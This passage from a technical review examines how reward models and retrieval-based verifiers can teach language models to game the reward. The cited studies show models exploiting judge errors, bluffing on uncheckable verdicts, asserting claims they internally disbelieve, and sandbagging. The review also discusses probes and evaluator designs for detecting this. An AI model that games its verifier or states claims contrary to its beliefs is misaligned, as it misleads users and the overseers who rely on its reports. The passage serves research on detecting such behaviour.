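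These models adapted to their verifiers, which makes it more plausible that a model could learn to predict a verifier's mistakes. But the padding consisted largely of true statements that the model presumably believed. A model can choose its topics solely by what the verifier will accept and still be honest in everything it says. Adapting to the judge's preference for certain styles is closer to evaluation simulation, because that preference is an error in how the judge assesses accuracy, but a model can also adopt a more pleasing style without making a false claim.

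### Verifier errors that grow during training

In the padding experiments, the verifier was often right about each claim, and the problem was that the reward ignored relevance. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model exploits a verifier's errors. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The reward came from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for each question, and a judging model marked which criteria the answer met.

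Some training runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three more capable models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

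Some of the rise under the weak judge may have happened because the model ran out of real improvements to make, which would leave more errors among the new credits. But the weak judge's scores also kept rising after those of the three reference models levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain in the second half of training. These results fit Friedl and colleagues' argument that an evaluator's learnable mistakes push a model towards predicting the evaluator.

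In most of the exploited errors, the judge was wrong about what an answer contained. It might credit an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or infer a point the answer never made. A model can exploit such errors by giving incomplete answers, without having to say anything it disbelieves.

The two training judges made similar kinds of error in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. A second judge used to evaluate a model may therefore make fewer mistakes than the first and still miss the same kinds of falsehood.

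Some problems remained even with a stronger judge. On the medical questions, the three reference models preferred the model trained with this judge in 85.8% of cases when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model in 78.4% of cases without it. They rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the model trained on them wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Chen and colleagues penalised any contradiction, and their model made fewer claims. The reward's design therefore affects factual accuracy even when the judge applies it well. Neither experiment measured whether its model believed the false claims it made.

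Giving a verifier more evidence doesn't necessarily help if it judges that evidence poorly. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding visual evidence to the reward increased gaming when the verifier looked for keywords and reduced it when a model judged the meaning. Retrieving more documents might similarly do little to improve a retrieval-based verifier whose judging model is unreliable.

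*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks on which a program can check every output exactly, so it doesn't rely on a panel of models to judge correctness. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model against deliberately degraded verifiers while the exact checker scored each response. In every replication, training on one overly lenient verifier produced a lower true reward than training on the exact one, and training on a second lenient verifier produced a still lower one. Like the digit experiment by Moya and colleagues, this design shows the gap between reward and correctness but doesn't measure what the model believes.

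### Fewer errors that are harder to notice

Training can also make the remaining errors harder for people to find. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, with a reward for matching a reference answer. Training raised the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, from 60.7% to 77.3%. Ten people then judged 200 of that model's false descriptions against the images, 100 from before training and 100 from after. They detected 70% of the errors from before training and 60% of those from after.

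Training may have removed the obvious errors first and left the subtle ones. That is a simpler explanation than the model learning to deceive people, which is what the result looks like. The reward gave the model no reason to deceive anyone, because it didn't include human judgments and a false answer earned nothing however convincing it was. With only 100 descriptions from each model, chance may also account for part of the difference.

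Pang and colleagues then increased the penalty for wrong answers to questions that people found hard to check. Detection rose to 77.2%, and overall accuracy rose slightly, to 79.0%.

Their rewards came from answer keys, not retrieved documents, but the result also matters for auditing factuality training. If the same pattern holds, the errors left after training will be harder to recognise than the starting model's, so an auditor who finds fewer errors may overestimate the improvement.

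### Comparing beliefs with claims before and after training

To tell whether training has taught a model to report its beliefs or to predict the verifier, researchers would need to measure both what the model believes and what it claims, before and after training, on questions the verifier can't judge reliably. The most useful questions are those on which the verifier's documents are wrong, because the two policies then give different answers whenever the model's own belief is correct.

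If a model called the MacMasters story a hoax before training and repeats it as fact afterwards, training may have misinformed it, or it may be simulating the verifier without believing the story. Distinguishing these possibilities requires measuring the model's beliefs. Measuring them only after training would reveal a mismatch between belief and claim, but not whether training had caused it.

The same measurements would help interpret abstention. A model that answers "I don't know" may have no firm belief, or it may have one that it expects the verifier to reject. The accuracy figures from Chen and colleagues suggest that the first case is much more common on PopQA, but they show little about questions where the model has good reason to disagree with the web.

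A search of the 2026 literature found no study that makes this comparison for factuality training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using prompts that present a false statement as fact. It compares an internal measure of falsity before and after fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning. The original model's activations mark the statement as false, but they no longer do after the model is trained to rely on the prompt.

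Such a change could mean that the model now accepts the statement, or that training has altered its activations so that the measure no longer works. The researchers therefore refitted the measure to each trained model, which didn't change the results. They also challenged the models on 80 false facts. The model trained with reinforcement learning more readily gave up the facts that its activations marked more strongly as false (correlation −0.37). A study of factuality training would need similar checks.

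*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses a simulator that can calculate exactly what an agent should believe given the evidence. The agent writes down its belief before each action, so researchers can easily see when the two don't match. But training can also shape what the agent writes down, and a model that had learned to satisfy its evaluator might state whatever belief the evaluator rewards.

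Chen and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could repeat the training and add the missing measurements. Those researchers would also need control questions on which the documents are right. If the measure of belief changed as much on those questions as on the ones with false documents, it would be hard to attribute the change to the false documents.

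## Testing whether a model knows something it does not report

To find out whether a model is withholding what it knows, a tester has to compare three answers to the same question: the one the model believes, the one it gives and the one the verifier would accept. This works only on questions where the verifier would accept a wrong answer, so the tester needs another source for the correct answers.

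### Choosing the questions

Good sources of test questions are exposed hoaxes, corrected records and specialist work that few web pages mention. The tester runs the verifier on both the right answer and the popular one, and keeps the question if the popular answer is more likely to pass. The toaster question would qualify if the verifier used the documents available in 2020.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate this kind of advantage with Neptune. Astronomers could only infer the planet's position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. The tester's other source corresponds to the telescope.

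The test questions shouldn't come from the training set, because a model may have memorised the verifier's verdict on a particular question without adopting any general policy. The tester also needs control questions on similar subjects that the documents answer correctly.

### Ruling out ignorance

A model that names MacMasters because it never learned of the hoax is honest, so the tester has to discard questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Wang and colleagues ask each question with and without pressure to lie. In one of their settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers two-option questions either in a neutral context or after the user announces a harmful purpose. The researchers draw 20 answers in the neutral context and keep the question only if at least 75% are correct. They then count the model as honest on that question if its accuracy under pressure is at most 20 percentage points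 lower.

For factuality training, the starting model can serve as the neutral condition. If it gave the right answer at least 15 times out of 20, it probably knew the answer before training. But a model can pass a two-option test because it tends to choose the letter A, so the tester should vary the wording and the order of the options.

Training may have changed the model's beliefs, so they need to be measured again afterwards. One simple method is to quote a statement back to the model in a new conversation and ask whether it contains a falsehood. Wang and colleagues found that this separated lies from honest statements with an average AUROC of 0.82. (AUROC is the chance that a method rates a random lie as more likely to be a lie than a random honest statement, so guessing gives 0.5.) The best method they tried, which first fine-tuned the model for honesty, reached 0.88. Even models they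 had trained to lie often recognised their own lies in a different context.

This method is less reliable for a model that predicts a verifier, because the verifier also judges whether statements are true, and the model may give the verifier's judgment again. Asking about the facts behind the belief is safer, because the verifier would accept the truth about those. In the clock tower example, the tester can ask when Edith Marlow was born, when the builders finished the tower, and whether someone born in 1869 could have designed a building finished in 1871. If the model answers all three correctly and still names Marlow as the architect, its conclusion contradicts its own answers.

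Sometimes it is unclear what a model believes. Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to imitate a weaker model's solutions to mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the model might have known that its solutions were wrong, or it might have been confused while writing them. When the researchers let it also write the user's next message, the imagined user said there was an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the right ones. The model therefore seems to have recognised many of its errors, but this test gives too many false alarms to show whether it recognised the error in any particular solution.

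The researchers count a false statement as a lie if the model generally knows better, even if it was confused at that moment. This definition is sensible for catching every error the model could correct. But a tester who wants to know what the reward taught the model should record such confusion separately, because a model can be confused without having learned anything about the verifier.

### Interpreting the outcomes

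The table below applies the comparison to the toaster. The verifier uses the documents of 2020 in every row except the last, where it uses today's.

| Belief before training | Belief after | Answer after | Accepted answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoax | Hoax | No single inventor | MacMasters | Honest report |
| Hoax | Hoax | MacMasters | MacMasters | Prediction of the verifier, or repetition of the common answer |
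| Hoax | MacMasters | MacMasters | MacMasters | Training misinformed the model, or disturbed the measure of belief |
| MacMasters | MacMasters | MacMasters | MacMasters | Ignorance, so an honest mistake |
| Hoax | Hoax | "I don't know" | MacMasters | Withholding, which the reward may favour |
| MacMasters | MacMasters | No single inventor | No single inventor | Prediction of the verifier, although the answer is true |

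One question can't show that a model has a policy, so the tester needs rates. Suppose 200 questions pass the knowledge filter and the model still believes the right answer to each after training. It gave the popular wrong answer to 20% of them before training and 45% afterwards. On the control questions, the share of answers that contradict its beliefs rose from 4% to 5%. Training therefore moved about 24 percentage points of the answers from the model's beliefs towards the documents, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points. The starting model and the controls matter because, in this invented example, a tester who looked only at the trained model would have attributed all 45% to training.

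Another comparison can distinguish predicting the verifier from repeating what most people say. The tester could train two copies of the model, one with a verifier that retrieves documents repeating a set of popular errors and one with a verifier that retrieves documents correcting them, and then ask both copies about errors of the same kind that neither saw in training. If both still believe the corrections but only the first copy states the errors, the difference comes from the verifier. If both state the errors equally often, they are probably repeating common text, as the starting model may already have done.

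### Earlier test beds

Researchers began by building models that they knew had concealed knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge from quirky language models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2024) trained models to answer unreliably when the prompt named a particular character. Because the experimenters know the right answers and when the model should get them wrong, they can check whether a probe recovers the right answer from the model's activations when the model gives a wrong one.

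*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the SmartVault example. In its datasets, several measurements can all indicate that an outcome occurred, either because it did or because something tampered with them. A detector has to tell these cases apart.

Both designs give the tester an answer key that an ordinary training run lacks. Because the experimenters created the gap between truth and output themselves, these designs can show whether a method finds concealed knowledge, but not whether a reward for factuality causes a model to conceal knowledge. Later work has compared belief and output in models that acquired the gap through reinforcement learning.

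### Belief and claims after training on human feedback

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares what models claim with what they appear to believe, before and after training on human feedback. The models act as shopping assistants in a simulated marketplace. A customer asks about a product feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G, but can directly observe only the product's price. The assistant has private information that confirms the feature, rules it out, or leaves the question open.

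The training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. These are the percentages of cases in which Llama-3-8b then told the customer that the product had the feature:

| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

In the last row, the prompt told the assistant that the feature was missing, so ignorance can't explain the result. Before training, the assistant was 76 percentage points more likely to claim a feature that was present than one that was absent. After training, the difference was 30 points.

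To estimate belief, Liang and colleagues put the same matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and took the probability of the first token of its response. They then computed a "Bullshit Index",

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |\,r(p,y)\,|,$$

where $p$ is the model's probability that a statement is true, $y$ is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs exactly and 1 when they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 with training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers conclude that the model didn't become much more confused about the truth. It became less committed to reporting it.

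This is good evidence that a reward can make a model's claims differ from its beliefs. But the marketplace reward was far more one-sided than a typical retrieval-based verifier, because a customer who can't check the feature is happier with a "yes" whether or not it is true. That makes the reward more like the toaster question with the 2020 documents than like ordinary factuality training.

The index would also need adapting to detect a model that predicts a verifier. Suppose the model's beliefs are evenly split between true and false, and it departs from them only on the 5% of questions where the documents are wrong. Its index would be about 0.10, close to the 0 of a perfectly honest model. On those questions alone, it would always assert the opposite of what it believes, so the correlation would be −1 and the index would also be 0. Liang and colleagues check the sign of the correlation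 for this reason. A tester should do the same, and calculate the correlation separately for questions where the model's belief and the documents disagree.

The measure of belief, the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, is also an output of the trained model. In the marketplace setting, these answers differed enough from the model's claims to reveal a gap. A model also trained on multiple-choice questions might give the rewarded answer in both places, and the measurement would then miss the gap between what the model believes and what it claims. A probe on the model's activations doesn't rely on the model's answers in this way.

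### Paying for a verdict that nobody can check

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when a reward teaches a model to bluff, then uses a probe to examine models that learned to bluff. Its main example is a model that judges whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it has to give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm by running the function on it. No set of tests can fully confirm the answer "correct".

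The reward pays $r$ for a counterexample that the checker accepts and $b$ for the verdict "correct", which it doesn't check. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ only if the counterexample works, which happens at a rate $p$. The average payment for honesty is therefore $pr$, and honesty pays better when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

Group-relative training follows the same comparison. If a group of $n$ responses to a buggy program contains $k$ bluffs and $n-k$ attempts, their expected scores relative to the group average are

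$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr-b).$$

The kind of response that earns more on average becomes more likely. With $p=0.77$ and $b=0.6$, the values in one of their experiments, an accepted attempt has to earn more than about 0.78 for attempts to become more likely.

These formulas don't divide each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Chen and colleagues' method includes that step, but Bottman and Oblomkov left it out of their training. They calculated that including it would lower the threshold to about $r=b$ for one of their models, but didn't test this in a training run. The threshold would fall because, when $r$ is just above $b$, rewards differ only slightly in a group where every attempt succeeds, and dividing by that small spread strengthens the push towards attempting.

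Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs use propositional Datalog, a simple logic language, as a controlled substitute for code. Each problem consists of facts, rules (such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2") and a goal, and the model must decide whether the goal follows from the facts and rules. A proof certifies the answer "derivable", and a complete list of everything that follows certifies "underivable". They deliberately give "derivable" a reward of 0.6 without a valid proof, so that it stands in for the uncheckable "correct", and 1 with a valid proof. When they rewarded only valid certificates, the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

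Honesty here means the share of underivable problems that the model calls underivable, or of buggy programs that it calls buggy. This measures the model's behaviour but does not yet test what it believes. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started above $pr/b=1$ ended with honesty at 20% or less. Honesty collapsed in runs that started well below this threshold, but recovered in some that started slightly below it.

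### Why the threshold moves

A checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at making them, and $p$ rises. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with one that rewarded attempts at random, with probability equal to the starting model's $p$. The expected reward is the same at first, but random rewards don't train the model to make more valid attempts.

On Datalog problems with proofs two steps deep, they trained four runs under each reward at $pr/b=0.95$. Under the checker, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps, as the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87 and raised the current $pr/b$ above 1. Under the lottery, honesty ended at 1% or less in all four runs. The paper's title refers to the recovery under the checker, where the model stops bluffing only after its attempts become good enough to earn more reward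 than bluffing does.

Close to the threshold, the outcome depends partly on chance. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two checked runs recovered in time. The researchers also trained on harder problems, with proofs three steps deep, at a ratio of 0.92. Before training, they recorded a prediction that each checked run would have a 4% to 13% chance of recovering to 60% honesty and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs reached 60%, though they ended between 20% and 47%, and all three lottery runs collapsed.

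Another effect pushes the threshold up early in training. "Correct" is the right answer for correct programs, so rewards on those programs strengthen the same verdict that serves as a bluff on buggy ones. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is approximately

$$\tilde p\, r > b + c\,s\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}.$$

$\tilde p$ is the success rate, weighted towards problems on which the model still gives both verdicts. $W_t$ and $W_o$ measure how much its verdicts still vary on buggy and on correct programs, respectively, and $c$ is the reward for the right verdict on a correct program minus the reward for the wrong one. The factor $s$ measures how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one. Bottman and Oblomkov measured $s$ at close to 1, so the models' verdicts initially behaved almost like a single bias across all programs. Dividing both sides by $b$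 puts the threshold at $1+\kappa$ instead of 1, where $\kappa$ is the last term of the formula divided by $b$. As a model gives the right verdict on correct programs more consistently, $W_o$ falls and $\kappa$ falls with it.

A run with $pr/b$ between 1 and $1+\kappa$ therefore becomes less honest before it becomes more honest. At $pr/b=1.25$, one code model labeled none of the buggy programs as buggy by step 30, but labeled 39% of them as buggy by step 100. A tester who examined it only at step 30 would have predicted that it would never recover.

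### The ceiling and the payment schedule

Raising the reward for the honest verdict helps only up to a point, because it also makes the models more likely to call correct programs buggy. The table gives the percentage of buggy programs that each model called buggy and the percentage of correct programs that it called correct. The results for trained models are from step 100, except for Phi-3.5-mini at 1.25, which ran for 200 steps.

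| $pr/b$ | Qwen coder, buggy | Qwen coder, correct | Phi-3.5-mini, buggy | Phi-3.5-mini, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
| 2 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

At a ratio of 3, both models falsely accuse about half of the correct programs. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov had calculated from the models' gradients that this spillover should start at a ratio of about 2.2. The results fit this prediction, although each setting was run only once. A tester who measured only bug detection would rate the last row as the most honest.

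The same analysis suggests how a designer could eventually use a smaller reward for honest verdicts than the starting model's threshold requires. The designer would begin with a large reward, with the checker on, so that the success rate rises. They would then cut the reward to the intended lower level once the current success rate times $r/b$, calculated at that level, exceeds 1.

They tried this on Datalog. They trained one model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate from 0.77 to 0.87. They then cut the reward to the level at which the starting model had a ratio of 0.95. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 steps, while models trained at that level from the beginning had fallen to between 6% and 48% before recovering. On the harder problems, the initial high-reward phase rewarded only valid certificates. Three runs that followed this phase stayed at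 least 67% honest at a reward level where models trained without it had fallen to between 4% and 15%.

The check also mattered in the generous phase. When a lottery rewarded attempts in that phase, the success rate didn't rise, and after the cut honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. That recovery started from a ratio of 0.93, so waiting until the ratio exceeds 1 may be more cautious than necessary. These models all have at most 3.8 billion parameters, so we don't yet know whether the schedule works for larger ones.

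### What the collapsed models still represented

A model that always answers "derivable" might have lost the ability to recognise underivable problems. To rule this out, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the starting model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it answered. They fitted the probe on 70% of 800 problems, tested it on the rest, and chose the layer where it was most accurate, at 99%. Each underivable problem has a derivable twin that differs in one term of one rule, so the probe couldn't succeed by counting facts or rules.

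They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten models from the two-step experiments whose honesty had collapsed. These models almost never called a problem underivable, but the probe still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones from the models' activations, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

The probe's original cutoff no longer worked because training had raised the scores of underivable problems. In the collapsed models, it classified between 55% and 98% of these problems as derivable. Their average score was between −9 and −18 in the models that stayed honest and between +2 and +13 in the collapsed ones, where derivable problems averaged +22 to +27. A tester who used the old cutoff would have concluded that the collapsed models now believed their answers. Testers can avoid this mistake by comparing the scores of true and false cases within each model.

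Probes refitted to the collapsed models reached at least 97.5% accuracy. But refitting uses the correct labels again, so a refitted probe may detect information that the trained model no longer connects with truth. The unchanged probe is stronger evidence that the original distinction survived.

### How this compares with a contradiction-only rule

A contradiction-only rule also rewards statements the verifier can't check. In the earlier illustration, a claim that no document covers passes 97% of the time, while a checkable claim the model holds with 90% confidence passes 86% of the time. If the undocumented claim is the sure thing, $pr/b$ is 0.86/0.97, or about 0.89, so the reward for passing with the checkable claim would have to be at least 1.13 times as large to compete.

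"I don't know" is an even closer match because it always earns the full reward under Chen and colleagues' rule, so the ratio $pr/b$ equals an answer's acceptance rate and can never exceed 1. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. When they set the penalty at four times the threshold value, the model abstained on at least 99% of problems, including those it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Chen and colleagues' model abstained far less often, perhaps because their scoring produces no update when every answer in a group passes.

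The comparison doesn't work when a model has to choose between an undocumented claim and its denial, because the verifier passes both and a bluff earns no more reward than the truth. In the code task, only the honest verdict needs a certificate, which gives the bluff an advantage that grows as the model gets worse at finding counterexamples.

Proofs and tests are also more reliable than web pages. A valid Datalog proof settles the question, which eight passages naming MacMasters cannot do. When retrieval-based answers succeed more often, the tester therefore can't tell from the success rate whether they have become more accurate or agree more closely with mistaken pages. The race shows that a checker can restore honesty by rewarding improvement, but only if it rewards true certificates.

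The finding that the probe's distinction survived may not carry over either. In Datalog, answering "derivable" earned 1 with a valid proof and 0.6 without one, so even a collapsed model gained from working out what follows from what. Training on the toaster documents of 2020 would offer no comparable reward for retaining the knowledge that MacMasters is a hoax.

### What a probe may be measuring

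A probe finds whatever in the activations best predicts its training labels, which may not be the model's belief. Before reinforcement learning, the Datalog model gave the right verdict on about 99% of underivable problems, so training a probe on the truth was nearly the same as training it on the verdict the model was about to give. The same labels also tracked whether the checker could accept a proof, because it accepts one only if the goal is derivable.

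After the collapse, the model gave the same verdict to both kinds of problem, so a probe that tracked only the final verdict couldn't have told them apart. But the probe might have tracked the model's remaining doubt about that verdict. A model could assign "derivable" a probability of 99.9% for a derivable problem and 97% for an underivable one, and those probabilities would also rank the problems correctly. Comparing the probe with the model's verdict probabilities would show whether the probe adds information. The probe might also track the expected success of a proof, and Bottman and Oblomkov report no control for this.

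In factuality training, a serious concern is that a probe meant to detect what the model believes may instead detect its prediction of the verifier's verdict. Suppose a tester fits a probe to 1,000 statements, and the verifier's documents are right about 950 of them. A probe that tracked only what the documents support would be 95% accurate and could easily be mistaken for a measure of truth, but it would be wrong on all of the other 50. The tester should report results on those 50 separately, and include both false statements that the documents support and true ones that they contradict. If there are too few such statements, the tester can create more by teaching the starting model facts that the documents omit or contradict.

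A second probe, fitted to the verifier's verdicts instead of the truth, also helps. If the two probes give the same results wherever truth and verdict differ, the tester hasn't isolated either signal. Two other useful controls are a classifier that sees only the question's text, which shows how much a probe could achieve from wording alone, and a probe fitted to shuffled labels, which shows how much it can achieve by memorising.

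Even a well-controlled probe may not transfer to new kinds of falsehood. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on simple pairs of honest and dishonest responses and tested it on lies told in role-play. Earlier researchers had reported an AUROC of 0.964 for this test on Llama 3.3 70B. Wang and colleagues used a similar method on Claude Haiku 3.5 and got 0.696, which rose only to 0.816 after they adjusted the method. Their probes did poorly on the model trained to hide that it exploits reward models.

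Probes built for a particular subject seem more dependable than general ones. According to Bottman and Oblomkov's description of *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), after reinforcement learning, probes refitted for the task's domain could still separate honest code from code that cheated its tests, while general deception probes did much worse. Someone testing factuality training should therefore fit the probe to factual questions like those in the test, rather than assume that a general lie detector will work.

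A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use when it answers. The tester can check for this by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the answers change. Bottman and Oblomkov cite experiments in which editing activations restored abilities that models had been trained or told to hold back. If a shift towards "false" makes the model stop naming MacMasters without changing its answers to the control questions, the probe has found something that influences what the model says about him. If nothing changes, the tester can't yet say whether the model believes the hoax, and should rely more on its answers about the facts behind it.

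## Changing the training to favour honest reports

A developer whose model has learned to predict its verifier can change the documents, the size of the rewards, the evaluator or what the reward measures. With the easier changes, the reward still depends only on the model's answers. Friedl and colleagues' theorem shows that these changes can't guarantee honesty as long as training doesn't favour some agents over others that are equally capable, though they may make honesty more likely. The harder changes also use the model's activations, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

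### More sources, fresher documents and a stronger judge

The simplest remedy is a better verifier. It can fetch current pages instead of stored ones, search archives that ordinary search engines omit, or use a more capable judging model. Each improvement lets the verifier correctly judge some claims it used to get wrong, and on those claims the honest answer starts to receive a higher reward than the answer that matched the verifier's earlier mistake.

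In the illustrative mixture, 80% of claims are within the verifier's reach, 15% have no evidence and 5% concern a popular error that the documents repeat. If a better verifier halves the last two shares, the average of $s-f$ rises from 0.69 to 0.79, and the average gain from predicting the verifier falls from 0.028 to 0.014 per claim. But wherever the documents still repeat a popular error, the answer that agrees with them still earns 0.56 more than the honest one. The remaining errors are probably also the hardest to remove, because many sources share them.

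Christiano and colleagues consider the same remedy for the SmartVault, using many cameras that watch one another. They think it sensible but don't want to depend on it, because it may fail against a more capable system and the owner would have to keep adding cameras as the system improved. Even without tampering, a model that combines facts from thousands of web pages can reach conclusions that none of them states, and adding pages may never enable the verifier to check those conclusions.

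### Paying less when the evidence is weak

Another option is to keep the verifier and trust it less on some claims, as Xie and colleagues do in *FARCA* by giving less weight to verdicts that barely depend on the key evidence. GPT-4o splits the model's reasoning into separate facts and records which words state each one. If $r$ is the verifier's score for a fact and $\tilde r$ its score without the most similar evidence sentence, the weight is

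$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta-0.16)/0.2}}, \qquad \Delta = |r-\tilde r|,$$

where 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data.

The weight determines how far the verdict can alter the update on the words that state the fact:

$$\bar A = (1-w)A + w\,r\,|A|.$$

Here $A$ is the response's ordinary score relative to its group, which depends on its format, its average weighted factual score and whether its final answer matches an answer key. Suppose a response with $A=1$ contains a fact that the verifier scores at −0.8. With a weight of 0.9, the update on the words stating that fact is −0.62, so training discourages them even though the response scored well overall. With a weight of 0.31, the update is +0.44, so training reinforces them.

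The lowest weight this formula can give is 0.31, because $\Delta$ can't be negative. A verdict that doesn't depend on the deleted sentence therefore keeps nearly a third of its full influence.

Xie and colleagues first checked whether the weight rises with accuracy. They compared three verifiers with human judgments of facts from 100 questions, and each verifier was more accurate when deleting the key evidence changed its score more. They then trained two models with three billion parameters each. The table gives the average score of one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on four tests of factual accuracy.

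| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Rewards for format and final answer only | 23.2 |
| FARCA with every weight set to 1 | 24.4 |
| FARCA | 25.4 |

The weights account for about 0.9 points of the 7.4-point gain, and most of the gain came from rewarding correct final answers. The 0.9-point difference is small enough that repeated runs might change it.

The method tests whether a verdict depends on a document, not whether the document is right. Suppose a single page wrongly credits the clock tower to Edith Marlow, and deleting that sentence lowers the score from 0.9 to 0. The false credit then gets a weight of 0.98. If dozens of travel pages repeat it, deleting one sentence barely changes the score, and the weight falls to about 0.31. This weakens the reward for a popular error and for a well-documented truth equally.

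When the weight is low, the update to the words comes mostly from the reward for the whole response, so a made-up remark may become more likely if the final answer is right. A developer could avoid this by making no update on weakly supported claims. That removes the simulator's advantage on those claims, but also any extra reward for the honest answer. If the starting model would have named Marlow, training on that question doesn't discourage it from doing so, and its behaviour depends on what it learns from other questions.

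### Making the evaluator harder to predict

Christiano and colleagues looked for training questions that would fool an ordinary observer but whose answers the trainers knew. In one version, a trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to deceive a second person watching the video, and then labels what really happened. Similarly, in factuality training, an archivist who has a town's building contracts could write questions about buildings that the web credits to the wrong architect, and supply the right answers.

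Her questions lower the reward of a model that predicts web pages, but not of one that predicts what an archivist could establish from the contracts. That second model still gives users the conventional answer where no contract survives. Christiano and colleagues found the same difficulty when they imagined giving the person AI assistants. The assistants would help people understand more, but explaining everything a model has learned might take far more computation than training it did. A reporter could then predict the best-assisted human and still leave out whatever that human couldn't understand.

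Other researchers tried to get past this limit by extrapolation. After the report, the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in a contest and gave prizes to 32 of them. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas. One is to train a model on judgments from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, with each judgment labelled by its evaluator's place in the series, and then ask the model for the judgment of an evaluator far beyond the last.

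For a retrieval-based verifier, the label could be the year of the documents. The model would learn what a verifier accepts when it uses pages from 2014, 2020 and 2026, and the developer would then ask for an answer with the label 2060. The toaster hoax would be a helpful training example, because the accepted answer changes once editors expose it. But since no training example has the label 2060, the model may treat it as a misprint for 2026, or guess what people in 2060 will write, instead of reporting what it believes. If the developer leaves out the labels, the model could learn to predict an evaluator that is slightly better than the last one but has the same blind spots.

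A proposal from the discussion of the ELK report would instead hide from the model which experts it has to satisfy. For each training question, the developer would draw 50 experts at random from a pool of 100 and reward agreement with that panel. There are about $10^{29}$ possible panels, far too many for the model to simulate one by one.

A developer could similarly give the verifier a random selection of archives for each question. The model's best answer would still depend only on the average verdict, so it wouldn't need to predict every selection. Suppose six in ten archives settle who designed the tower, with an $s-f$ of 0.9, and four in ten repeat the false credit, with an $s-f$ of −0.7. The average is 0.26, so an honest model earns more than the simulator. If nine in ten repeat the false credit, the average is −0.54 and the simulator earns more. Drawing archives at random helps if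 most of them are right, but not if most have copied the same error.

### Making simulation more costly

If the two policies earn the same reward, a penalty on something other than their answers might still distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues considered several such penalties and found a counterexample to each, though they thought some would at least make it harder for the human simulator to do well in training.

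One option is to penalise complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a description of how people reason. But the direct translator may become more complex as the predictor grows, while that description doesn't, so the penalty could end up favouring the simulator. A retrieval-based verifier raises the same problem, because the rule "give the answer that the pages give" stays short however much knowledge a language model contains.

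A penalty on *computing time* seems more promising, because an honest reporter can reuse work that the predictor has already done, but it fails if the training questions are so easy that simulation also takes little time. With a retrieval-based verifier, the penalty would backfire on the clock tower question, where naming Marlow takes less computing, but it might help where the pages contradict one another. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever enough choice of dataset could make this penalty work.

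"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. This should discourage the human simulator, which needs the predicted video, because the predictor computes the video last. The counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, so that what the owner will believe is settled before what happens to the diamond. Similarly, a language model may have the popular answer about the tower before it has compared the dates, and a penalty on late results would then favour the popular answer.

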